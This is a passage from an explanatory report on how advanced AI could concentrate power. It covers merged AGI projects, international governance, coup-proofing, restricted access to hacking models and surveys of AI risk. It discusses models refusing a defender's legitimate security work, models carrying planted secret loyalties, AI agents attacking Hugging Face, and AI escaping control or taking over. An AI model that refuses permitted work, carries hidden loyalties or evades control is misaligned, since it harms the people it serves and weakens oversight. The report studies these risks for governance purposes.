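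The games offer less support for the idea that one project ends up in charge. Two or more teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, and teams rarely won early through a decisive advantage in hacking. Players also tended to doubt that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wonder whether that reflects sound judgement or a lack of imagination, and they cite the power of the East India Company in the eighteenth century.

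Role-play is only a limited guide to real decisions, and some of the patterns came partly from the rules. For example, when the American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator could make it pass extra tests for opposition in Congress or the courts, so nationalisation was unsurprisingly easier in China. The designers also assumed that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The same three people designed the game, facilitated it and wrote the report on it, and their standard record form covered only 17 of the 43 games. The Chinese teams' greater caution mostly reflects how Europeans and Americans imagine Chinese leaders.

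Games also end, so players who cheat on the last turn face no customers, courts or voters afterwards, and they probably cheat more than real executives would. But they can't become billionaires by winning, which may make them less eager to race. The games are most useful for finding sequences of events that planners might overlook, such as a last-minute theft that restarts a race everyone thought was over, but they can't be used to estimate how likely those events are.

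### Does racing lead to secrecy, and secrecy to power?

In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes one way a race could concentrate power. He expects the first company with AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to automate research. Competition gives the company a reason to do this, since rivals would learn from an announcement what was possible, and might then spend more or try to steal the AGI. Only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know about it. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, while the company's leaders and some executive branch officials decided what to do about their concerns. Courts, legislators and other companies couldn't resist this concentration of power if they didn't know about it.

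A company's secrecy about its models' capabilities is much more dangerous to the distribution of power than secrecy about its training methods. A company can keep its methods secret and still tell everyone how capable its models are, so that outsiders know whom to worry about.

In 2026 there was more secrecy about methods, but also more disclosure about capabilities. Anthropic began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and trade secrets limited what evaluators could see. But METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic's rules for evaluators allow it to remove sensitive information from their reports, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

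Withheld releases are harder to classify. Whatever Anthropic's motive for keeping Mythos from the general public for months, the company and its selected customers had a better model than everybody else during that time. But the public knew that Mythos existed, whereas Kokotajlo fears an AGI that is kept secret.

The rival view is that competition is the main protection against any one project. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators in September but insisted that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Competitors give customers and employees somewhere else to go. They can also spread good practices. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice brought them to Anthropic, and that those companies usually become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

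OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made the same day as Anthropic's, fits this view well. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause fits the view that racing makes developers careless. But too much else was happening to tell what competition caused in either case. OpenAI may have matched its rival to protect its reputation, or because the Hugging Face attack had frightened its leaders. Anthropic's delay came during a close race, but also after months of rapid progress, around the time of its stock-market listing, and while new laws were under discussion. Its shares rose the day Amodei announced the delay, though investors' reaction is hard to interpret because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

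The public record is also selective, because companies have good reason to announce a pause for safety and to keep quiet about shortened tests. Counting announced pauses would therefore make the industry look more careful than it is. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need regular figures from several companies on the staff time and computing power they devote to safety, both when each company was well ahead and when a rival was close. They would also need to see training schedules as they stood before a company changed them, which embedded evaluators could record.

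## Would one combined project be safer than several rivals?

A government worried about racing could merge its country's frontier projects, or close all but one. The remaining project could spend longer on testing without being overtaken by a domestic rival. It would also have sole access to the country's best AI, and government backing. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these effects for the United States and its allies.

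| Consideration | Effect of a merger | Confidence in the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Less | Fairly high, but the size is unclear |
| Racing with China | More or less | Low; the best guess is more |
| Security against theft | Models harder to steal, but thieves try harder | Low |
| Speed of American progress | Faster or slower | Low |
| Power concentration | More | Fairly high, but the size depends on the project's design |

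### Racing, theft and speed

A merged project would have no Western rivals, although teams inside it might still compete. But a merger would also remove the reasons competing companies have to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation could restrain several companies without merging them, so the fair comparison is between one project and several regulated ones. The amount of racing might differ only slightly between the two.

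A merger's effect on the race with China depends on how it changes the American lead, because a country further ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, and pooling all its chips brings its AGI forward by six months. If China responds by speeding up by three months, the lead grows to ten months. If China speeds up by eight, the lead shrinks to five. China might respond by merging its own projects more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause, however long their lead.

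Theft involves a similar trade-off. If five projects each have a 10% chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year, and the chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will lose a model. A single project would be safer unless its greater value to thieves pushed its risk above 41%. It could draw on the government's best security, but it might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought expects China to respond most strongly because it has the resources and the motive. A merger would therefore protect models better against weaker thieves, including small malicious groups, than against China.

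Pooling chips should speed up a combined project's research, while bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas should slow it down. Readers of the analysis argued about precedents. The Manhattan Project moved quickly, but hardly anyone in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it. Fusion research slowed after governments concentrated their money on one type of reactor, although the difficulty of fusion may have been a bigger cause. Neither case closely resembles a merger of several fast-moving companies.

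Speed also affects the other comparisons. One reader pointed out that most of the dangers depend on how capable AI is rather than on the date. If a merged project reached a dangerous capability a year sooner, researchers would have a year less to prepare for it, even if the project was more careful.

### Who would lose power in a merger?

Rival companies have staff skilled enough to notice a secret loyalty, and they have a commercial reason to expose it. Merging the companies would remove that check. It would also remove the pressure to sell good models cheaply, so the project could keep its best systems for itself. And it would bring the project closer to the government, because a president with limited time could work much more closely with one company than with five.

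The government could require the project to let other companies sell its models, but this rule would constrain the project less than competition would. A company with rivals loses customers if it stops selling good models, whereas a monopoly that breaks the rule only has to persuade or defy the people enforcing it. Forethought has not seen a plan that comes close to solving this problem.

Its tentative best guess is that centralising would be bad overall because of the danger to the distribution of power. It also suggests that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

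It also doubts that a merger is inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, for example, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. A government could also limit the leader's advantage by making it sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. Rivals would be about a year behind if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and about seven weeks behind if it doubled every half month. Because the rule limits the lead in capability, the permitted lead in months would shrink automatically during an intelligence explosion. But more companies would then have models worth stealing.

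### What if AI is likely to escape control?

Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many other estimates. Several readers thought that its conclusion depended on this low estimate. Suppose an AI takeover and a permanent dictatorship would be equally bad, and a merger would cut the chance of a takeover by a quarter but add five percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship. If the chance of a takeover starts at 8%, the merger lowers it by only two points, so it does more harm than good. If it starts at 40%, the merger lowers it by ten points and is the safer choice. A dictator would also need AI that follows orders, so people who expect AI to escape everyone's control have less reason to care who owns it.

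Another reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. If each project carries a 5% risk, five independent projects carry a combined risk of about 23%. The difference would probably be smaller, because companies use similar methods and might all succeed or fail together. A single project rushing to beat China could also carry more than a 5% risk. The argument also assumes that one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, even if other projects have good systems to defend against it.

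Other readers doubted that a government would run the project well. One feared that President Trump would choose a director who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. After a merger, dissatisfied customers and staff would have no rival company to turn to. The risk of incompetence is a particular problem for people who favour centralising because they fear accidents, since it would make accidents more likely.

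### A project confined to the first stage of training

Centralising only *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data, could keep some benefits of a merger. In Forethought's version, the project would be allowed to do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them for particular uses and sell access. A more detailed version, raised in discussion of the analysis, calls for more than five such companies and bars other Western projects from increasing their pre-training compute.

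Since the companies would compete for customers, the project could not charge users monopoly prices. It also could not use its AI to lobby politicians or shape public opinion. No Western rival could overtake it in pre-training, so it would have less reason to rush.

The detailed version has a large gap, however, because it lets the project build AI agents that do AI research. Those agents could start an intelligence explosion, so the project could pull far ahead of the companies while obeying the rules. Companies might also keep racing by rushing a later stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Developers have made large gains with this method since late 2024.

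If the project's director began to abuse the position, the companies might notice but could do little to stop it, because they would depend on the project for new models. The director could punish a troublesome company by delaying its next model. The government could close the project, but that would not help if the president was working with the director.

### Could the first project become a world government?

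Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that who runs an AGI project could matter far beyond the project's own country. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it will ultimately obey, and the most obvious choice is the project's governing board. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage before others reacted. It might build its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project would then be a world government in practice, perhaps without anyone having planned one. It might give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

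Forethought thinks some kind of intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but gives no probability for this outcome. Other countries might prevent it if the project depended on their factories for chips, because they could threaten to withhold the chips unless they got a copy of the model.

A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. A government project has no such overseer. A coalition of governments would be even harder for outsiders to resist, especially if it included every country essential for making advanced chips. Even so, the risk of a project becoming a world government is a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies, because its members could oppose an authoritarian turn by one of their partners from within.

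### The Intelsat model

Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global network of communications satellites in the 1960s, is a precedent for such a coalition. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had the technology to build the network alone, but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money, received a return, and had votes based on their estimated use of the network.

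The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement for some decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

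New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40% and began to move management away from the American company that had run the system. It is encouraging that the United States gave up its majority, as it had expected to. But superintelligence might give it the means to force other members to accept different terms, which its satellites did not.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* adapts this design. It proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a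 model or what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders.

The voting rules may offer less protection than they seem to. The requirement for six founders appears in the proposal's summary but not in its draft treaty. The treaty gives the other founders 15% of the shares, reserves 10% for countries that follow the rules, and offers the remaining 23% to later members and companies, though companies would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the count excluded their shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes (67.5%) and could make even major decisions alone. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could always block enforcement against itself.

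Physical controls might work better. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, perhaps through *Shamir's secret sharing*. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Two holders can draw the line and find the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing about it. With a more complicated curve, any six of the nine founders could be needed to recover the secret.

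Secret sharing protects a stored model, but the model has to be decrypted to run, and American officials might copy it while it runs in an American data centre. The switches would help more, because one founder could use them without winning a vote. Forethought concedes that the United States might reject them, and suggests letting each founder destroy only its own chips. But an American president who seized the project would then still have the American chips.

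The plan also doesn't solve the timing problem. The treaty would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. That could be years too late if the project gained a decisive advantage within months. A commenter on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* also doubted that a project with several governments could stop its technology from spreading, and that spread might help malicious users. Forethought still tentatively favours an international project, but it has become more hesitant, partly because it now gives more weight to the possibility of a fairly mild intelligence explosion.

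### Coup-proofing a national project

A national project would have no foreign partners to shut it down. Davidson and colleagues, in their report on AI-enabled coups, advise governments to avoid centralising unless they need to do so to reduce other risks, and to coup-proof any project they create. Several of their general recommendations could become rules for such a project:

- AI systems refuse to help anyone install secret loyalties or get around security, including the project's leaders.
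- Independent teams inspect the models, the training data and the code for secret loyalties.
- Several independent groups get access to the project's capabilities, so that one small group cannot keep them to itself.
- No single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and the armed forces buy such systems from more than one supplier.

Forethought suggests publishing the project's capabilities and risk analyses, and restricting its right to make money, invest in media companies or lobby.

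The rule about suppliers is hard to reconcile with having only one frontier project. Several companies could adapt the project's models for the army, but they would all start from the same original model. If the director had put a secret loyalty into that model, and the loyalty survived later training, it could affect every supplier's robots.

It is also unclear who could stop a president from ignoring the rules. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly allowed the National Security Agency to collect some communications without the warrants that a special court normally had to issue. The public did not find out until December 2005, but in March 2004 senior Justice Department officials refused to certify the programme as lawful. Bush renewed it anyway, and agreed to change it only after several of them prepared to resign. A project staffed mostly by AI would have fewer people who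 could threaten to resign.

A coup-proof project would therefore need someone outside the president's control who could physically halt it. Congress could, for example, appoint a body that held one of the keys needed to run the most capable models. That body would need its own technical experts, and AI good enough to check the project's claims. It would also have to exist before the project gained a large lead, because a president with a loyal AI workforce would have little reason to accept oversight afterwards.

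### Has the American government moved towards one project?

By December 2026 the US government had not merged the frontier projects, but it had become more involved in the companies running them. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that in June Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In July, Sam Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. A 5% stake would normally give the government little control over a company. But if it owned part of every leading company, it would profit from their success while deciding how strictly to regulate them.

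By then the government owned stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and had acquired them without approval from Congress. Nvidia was not among them, yet in November its board brought back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after removing him. Mint says the board did so after reported lobbying by the White House. If that is right, a president can influence who runs a company at the centre of AI without the government owning any of it.

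In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, so its report should be due around the beginning of February 2027. For now the force coordinates policy, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not be a research laboratory. Its report could still recommend something closer to a national project.

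Some members of Congress would rather regulate several companies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until new safety rules existed, and require federal approval before companies deployed advanced systems. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

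The Frontier Act is closer to the regulated competition that Forethought prefers, since it would leave several companies able to check one another. But the president can dismiss the commerce secretary, so a president could try to make the secretary use the act against a company that refused an improper request. The company could go to court, but its rivals would keep working while a judge decided whether the claimed danger was real.

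## Does restricting access to stop malicious use concentrate power?

When a company keeps a dangerous AI system away from attackers, its staff and a few chosen customers can still use it. If the company releases the system to everyone, nobody has a monopoly, but attackers get it too. This conflict is greatest for abilities that would help both a terrorist and somebody planning a coup, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

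### An argument from 2015

When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in 2015, they planned to give its work away. A journalist asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that because most people are good, many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied with a story in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). In the 1920s, some well-meaning people fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent one that anyone can build from car parts and send instructions to every household. But a small mistake in assembling it destroys half the planet, and everybody is dead within a week.

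Alexander was more worried about accidents than about terrorists. If a careful developer publishes its methods before it finishes testing them, the most careless person in the world can use them immediately. He thought openness made sense only if AI advanced slowly and was easy to control. Even then he saw little need for it, because a government would have time to break up a company that was becoming too powerful. His argument covers an ambitious company but not a government that wants the AI for itself.

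OpenAI no longer gives away its best models, but open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months. Withholding a model therefore delays attackers more than it stops them. Developers can also now withhold some of a model's functions and release the rest. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company sells the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit risky work in areas such as hacking and biology, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the public loses very little outside the restricted areas.

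### Who could use Mythos and Astra?

Anthropic restricted access to its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, much more tightly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before other developers had similar models.

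In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on each organisation's code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect over 100 million people. This is a sensible criterion, but Anthropic made the estimates itself. It also declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access.

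OpenAI made a similar choice in September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) rates GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", the first time the company has given a model that rating. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to give its advanced hacking functions to a few testers first. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testers included the US government and that OpenAI would not name the organisations involved.

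| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking functions |
|---|---|---|
| Who got access first | About 50 organisations | A small group of testers |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Stated grounds | They maintain software that many others rely on | They protect critical infrastructure |
| How long the limits lasted | About 200 organisations had access by June; security teams could apply for later Mythos models by October | OpenAI planned to widen access through its programme for defenders, but set no date |
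| What outsiders could check | Names of the launch partners and some of the flaws found | Some test results, but few of the testers' names |

Anthropic gave outsiders one way to check its claims. For many flaws that nobody had repaired yet, it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company wrote it by April. But outsiders can't use the hashes to tell whether Anthropic turned down an applicant for a bad reason. The company suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

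OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and makes them attest that their work is authorised. In a test of advanced hacking requests, the specialised model at the upper level, Daybreak Red, carried out 95%, compared with 2% for the general model at the lower level, Daybreak Blue. In November OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers, and the other approved customers were due to get it within weeks. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that the model's results have had little independent verification.

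The US government, as well as the companies, controlled who had access. Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 12 June (the date given by Cyber Security News) after the government issued an export control directive. It later restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval. A power company outside the US that relied on the model to defend itself would have lost it because of a US government decision.

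### What does Mythos mean for coups?

A model like Mythos could let fewer people stage a coup, since plotters could use it to cut a ministry's communications at the right moment or hijack military robots. Project Glasswing makes such attacks harder by giving defenders time to repair their systems, but it also lets one company decide whose systems get this help first. In a political crisis, plotters would have a reason to bribe, threaten or infiltrate that company. Governments may also decide that a country isn't fully sovereign if it needs an American company's permission to find the security flaws in its own networks.

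For now, Mythos probably matters more as a precedent than as a weapon for seizing power. Shutting down a network doesn't make soldiers obey, and armies have few fully autonomous weapons to hijack. People inside Anthropic have the most freedom to use the model. The company monitors customers' use and can cut off their access at any time, but it keeps the model itself. So adding another 150 customers does little to limit what Anthropic's leaders could do with it.

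### How narrow should the limits be?

Writing in a personal capacity in the essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, accepts restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks but opposes broad ones based on hypothetical dangers. He thinks a world in which only a chosen few can use the best AI would be highly unequal, even if everyone was well off.

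Barak expects AI to help defenders more than hackers, at least in the long run. Software companies now neglect security partly because programmers who look for bugs can't build new features at the same time. If programming becomes almost free, companies won't have to choose. A small hospital that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install its updates and watch its network all night. But hackers may adopt the technology sooner, so he wants at least as much effort to go into helping defenders as into blocking hackers.

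He is less sure about biology. Because open-weight models keep improving, he sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to give people time to build other defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new viruses early. He also thinks monitoring can deter people whom refusals don't. A North Korean intelligence officer risks little by asking an American model for help if the model can only refuse, but may not dare to ask if the request could expose the whole operation. Monitoring works only while the officer has to use a company's service, since nobody can monitor a downloaded model.

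Barak also objects to reserving powerful models for AI companies and national security agencies. He argues that their uses are the riskiest, so a model reliable enough for them should be reliable enough to release with good safeguards. This argument is only partly convincing because, as he admits, a billion users can attack a model's safeguards in ways that a small, closed group can't. But he is right that mistakes can go unnoticed for longer when few people are watching.

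The case for broader limits is that defenders need time. In June, Anthropic wrote that confirming software flaws, reporting them to maintainers and getting them fixed had become harder than finding them. Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term. Anthropic also thought no developer yet had safeguards good enough to release Mythos's full hacking ability safely. It expected many competitors to have similar models within six to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without protections.

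How long the limits should last depends on how quickly defenders work and how soon attackers get an equivalent model. Suppose defenders have 10,000 flaws to repair and can fix 1,500 a month. If everyone gets the model today, attackers can exploit any of the 10,000, but if its release is delayed six months, only 1,000 will be left. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, though, attackers can use it to look for the 4,000 flaws that remain. From then on, restricting the original model offers little protection and mostly inconveniences defenders.

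Some defenders already complain that access restrictions hinder them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but the models refused. According to Forlini, it had to use an open Chinese model instead. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models without safeguards.

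Temporary limits on a model's hacking functions, with a growing list of vetted users, seem unlikely to concentrate much power. Keeping a whole model inside a company or security agency indefinitely is much more dangerous, because those with access could use it for strategy, lobbying and AI research as well as hacking. Biology may still justify longer limits, since a security update can't protect people from a new virus.

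Fear of malicious use could lead a government to replace narrow limits on AI access with broad ones. In one of Barak's scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and bars all new models from general release. Soon only AI companies and national security agencies use the best systems, and China starts a secret project of its own. The attempt to stop malicious use has therefore concentrated access and made the race worse.

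### How many should have access?

The advice from Davidson and colleagues to give several independent groups access is a middle course between secrecy and open release. A simple calculation shows why it could work. Suppose each body with access has a 10% chance of falling under the control of people planning a coup and a 2% chance of letting attackers get the system. If the bodies are independent, the risks are:

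| Bodies with access | Chance that plotters control all of them | Chance that attackers get the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 200 | Almost zero | 98% |

The numbers are invented, but the first few bodies provide nearly all the protection against a coup, while the risk of a leak keeps growing as more are added. That protection depends on the bodies being independent. If one president appoints the heads of all three, the chance that plotters control them all could stay close to 10%. The bodies also have to use their access to watch one another.

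How many groups should have access to an AI ability depends on the ability. Davidson and colleagues would share strategic advice widely, because it is mostly harmless and very useful to people resisting a takeover. They would give hacking ability first to those who protect critical systems, and have others check that these defenders repair the flaws they find instead of exploiting them. Employees and auditors would get the best AI for research, so that nobody could use it to give an AI a secret loyalty too subtle for them to detect. Few people could use AI to design weapons, but several government bodies would oversee the work.

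Legislatures are an obvious choice for an independent body. Davidson and colleagues want representatives of every major party to be told what the best systems can do and how projects use them. Barak warns that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive branch and may be unable to check a government that works at the speed of AI. He would give journalists and ordinary citizens access to strong models too.

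### Safeguards inside the company

Other measures would make a system harder to misuse, whoever had access to it. Audits for hidden objectives can catch a loyalty to the chief executive as well as one planted by foreign spies. Because access to training data helps auditors so much, Davidson and colleagues would also let them see the training code and its change history. A sophisticated loyalty might need unusual code, which would be easier to spot than the loyalty itself. To protect its trade secrets, a company could let auditors question an AI system that had read the confidential material but could not repeat it.

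Ordinary security mostly guards against outsiders, but a chief executive can ask an employee for a copy of the model that has no safeguards. To prevent this, a company could require several people to approve any use of such a copy, and log everything they did with it. Different teams could write the model's rules, prepare its training data and train it, with a second person checking every piece of code. After training, the company could store a hash of the model in several places so that it could detect any later change. These measures would also hinder thieves. The weak point is *fine-tuning*, the further training that researchers routinely do, because it can remove a model's safeguards. The code checks would also fail if two conspirators approved each other's work.

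Companies can also publish the rules their models should follow. Outsiders could then test whether the models obey them, and it would be harder for a company to add a secret exception for its leaders. Davidson and colleagues also want the rules to require AI systems to obey the law, which would stop a model from helping either a terrorist or a president break it.

There is less agreement about what a model should do after refusing. Davidson and colleagues want it to alert independent people if somebody asks for help with a coup. Barak opposes letting AI systems leak classified information on their own judgement, even though he thinks Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance improved civil liberties. He points out that a human worker can go home, talk to neighbours and read the news, while a model on a classified network may know almost nothing about the wider situation. He would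 rather use AI as a monitor with strict instructions about what to report. Its operators could erase its memory afterwards, so it could see more secrets than any human inspector. But the people who write those instructions and read the reports need to be beyond the leader's control.

### What have companies adopted, and could a leader undo it?

Published rules are the most developed measure so far. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec", and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which Barak says has a thoughtful section on avoiding dangerous concentrations of power. External evaluation has begun, but evaluators still don't have the full access an employee has. METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work did not include an audit for secret loyalties.

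Several public bodies now have access to advanced hacking models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. This makes it harder for one government to monopolise such models, but none of the bodies listed is a legislature or a court. Public evidence is most limited for security measures that constrain the companies' own executives. The announcements of Project Glasswing and Astra describe how the companies vet customers, but not what would stop a chief executive from using the same functions.

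Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they expect some to survive. A government can't change its contract with an AI company on its own, for example, and other powerful people would resist losing their access or their right to information. A leader would also have less of an excuse to remove safeguards that barely slow researchers down.

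The point about contracts holds only if the company can withstand the consequences of refusing the government. A government that can suspend access to a model by directive has other ways to pressure the company, and a contract offers no protection if the president and the company's chief executive are working together.

Another of their arguments is that safeguards can help even if nobody is strong enough to resist a leader, because many people who would take power if it were easy would never plan a coup from the beginning. A leader who has to dismiss the auditors, change the model's rules and recruit several accomplices has more chances to reconsider, and other people have more chances to notice. Leaders also have a reason to accept safeguards while they don't know who will win the race, since the winner could be a rival. Once one project is clearly ahead, its leader loses that reason.

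## How have experts and surveys ranked the two dangers?

When a safeguard against malicious use makes it easier to concentrate power, somebody has to decide which danger matters more. Knowing how people who study AI risk compare the two would help, but researchers have hardly ever surveyed them on this. Researchers have mostly asked respondents to rate each danger on a long list separately, often grouping terrorists and dictators in the same category.

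### Risk researchers in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came closest to asking for a direct comparison. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an *existential catastrophe* (roughly, human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

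Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI. In the fourth, AI enabled or worsened a war between humans, and in the fifth, one or more actors intentionally misused AI. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%.

The misuse figure doesn't show which danger respondents ranked higher, because it covers both. In Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander's examples of misuse are terrorists who destroy the world, a dictatorship that crushes dissent forever, and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. A respondent who gave misuse 12% might have meant 10% for terrorists and 2% for dictators, or the reverse.

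Some respondents seem to have put permanent rule under "other scenarios". Samuel Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, drew on their written descriptions, some of which described AI making the world too stable and stuck in a very bad state. If these respondents meant permanent rule, part of the estimate for power concentration is in the largest and vaguest category, and nobody can separate it out using the published figures.

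Because the survey counts only existential catastrophes, it leaves out much of the harm that small groups could do. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not count if humanity fully recovered, whereas a permanent world dictatorship would.

The estimates are low even for existential catastrophe. According to Alexander, the median respondent put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at about 10%, though individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. If about 11% of that risk comes from misuse, the chance of an existential catastrophe through misuse is roughly 1%, although multiplying medians gives only a crude idea of the scale. The median respondent attributed a combined 50% of the risk to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI escapes human control.

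### Is an equal score a tie?

Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave an estimate of 70% or more. Almost two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Estimates were, on average, between 9 and 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. That distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different scenario.

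Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty people have about a fair die).

Respondents' answers depended somewhat on their field. Alexander noticed that people in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about controlling AI. He put the gap at something like 10% versus 15%. A survey that invited more policy researchers would probably have found misuse a bit more likely, even without new evidence about terrorists or dictators.

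Readers also objected to the definition of catastrophe. One pointed out that it seemed to include a nuclear war that better AI could have prevented, even if AI played no part in starting it. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made that clear. They also acknowledged that some scenarios overlapped and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

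### What do Martin's scores compare?

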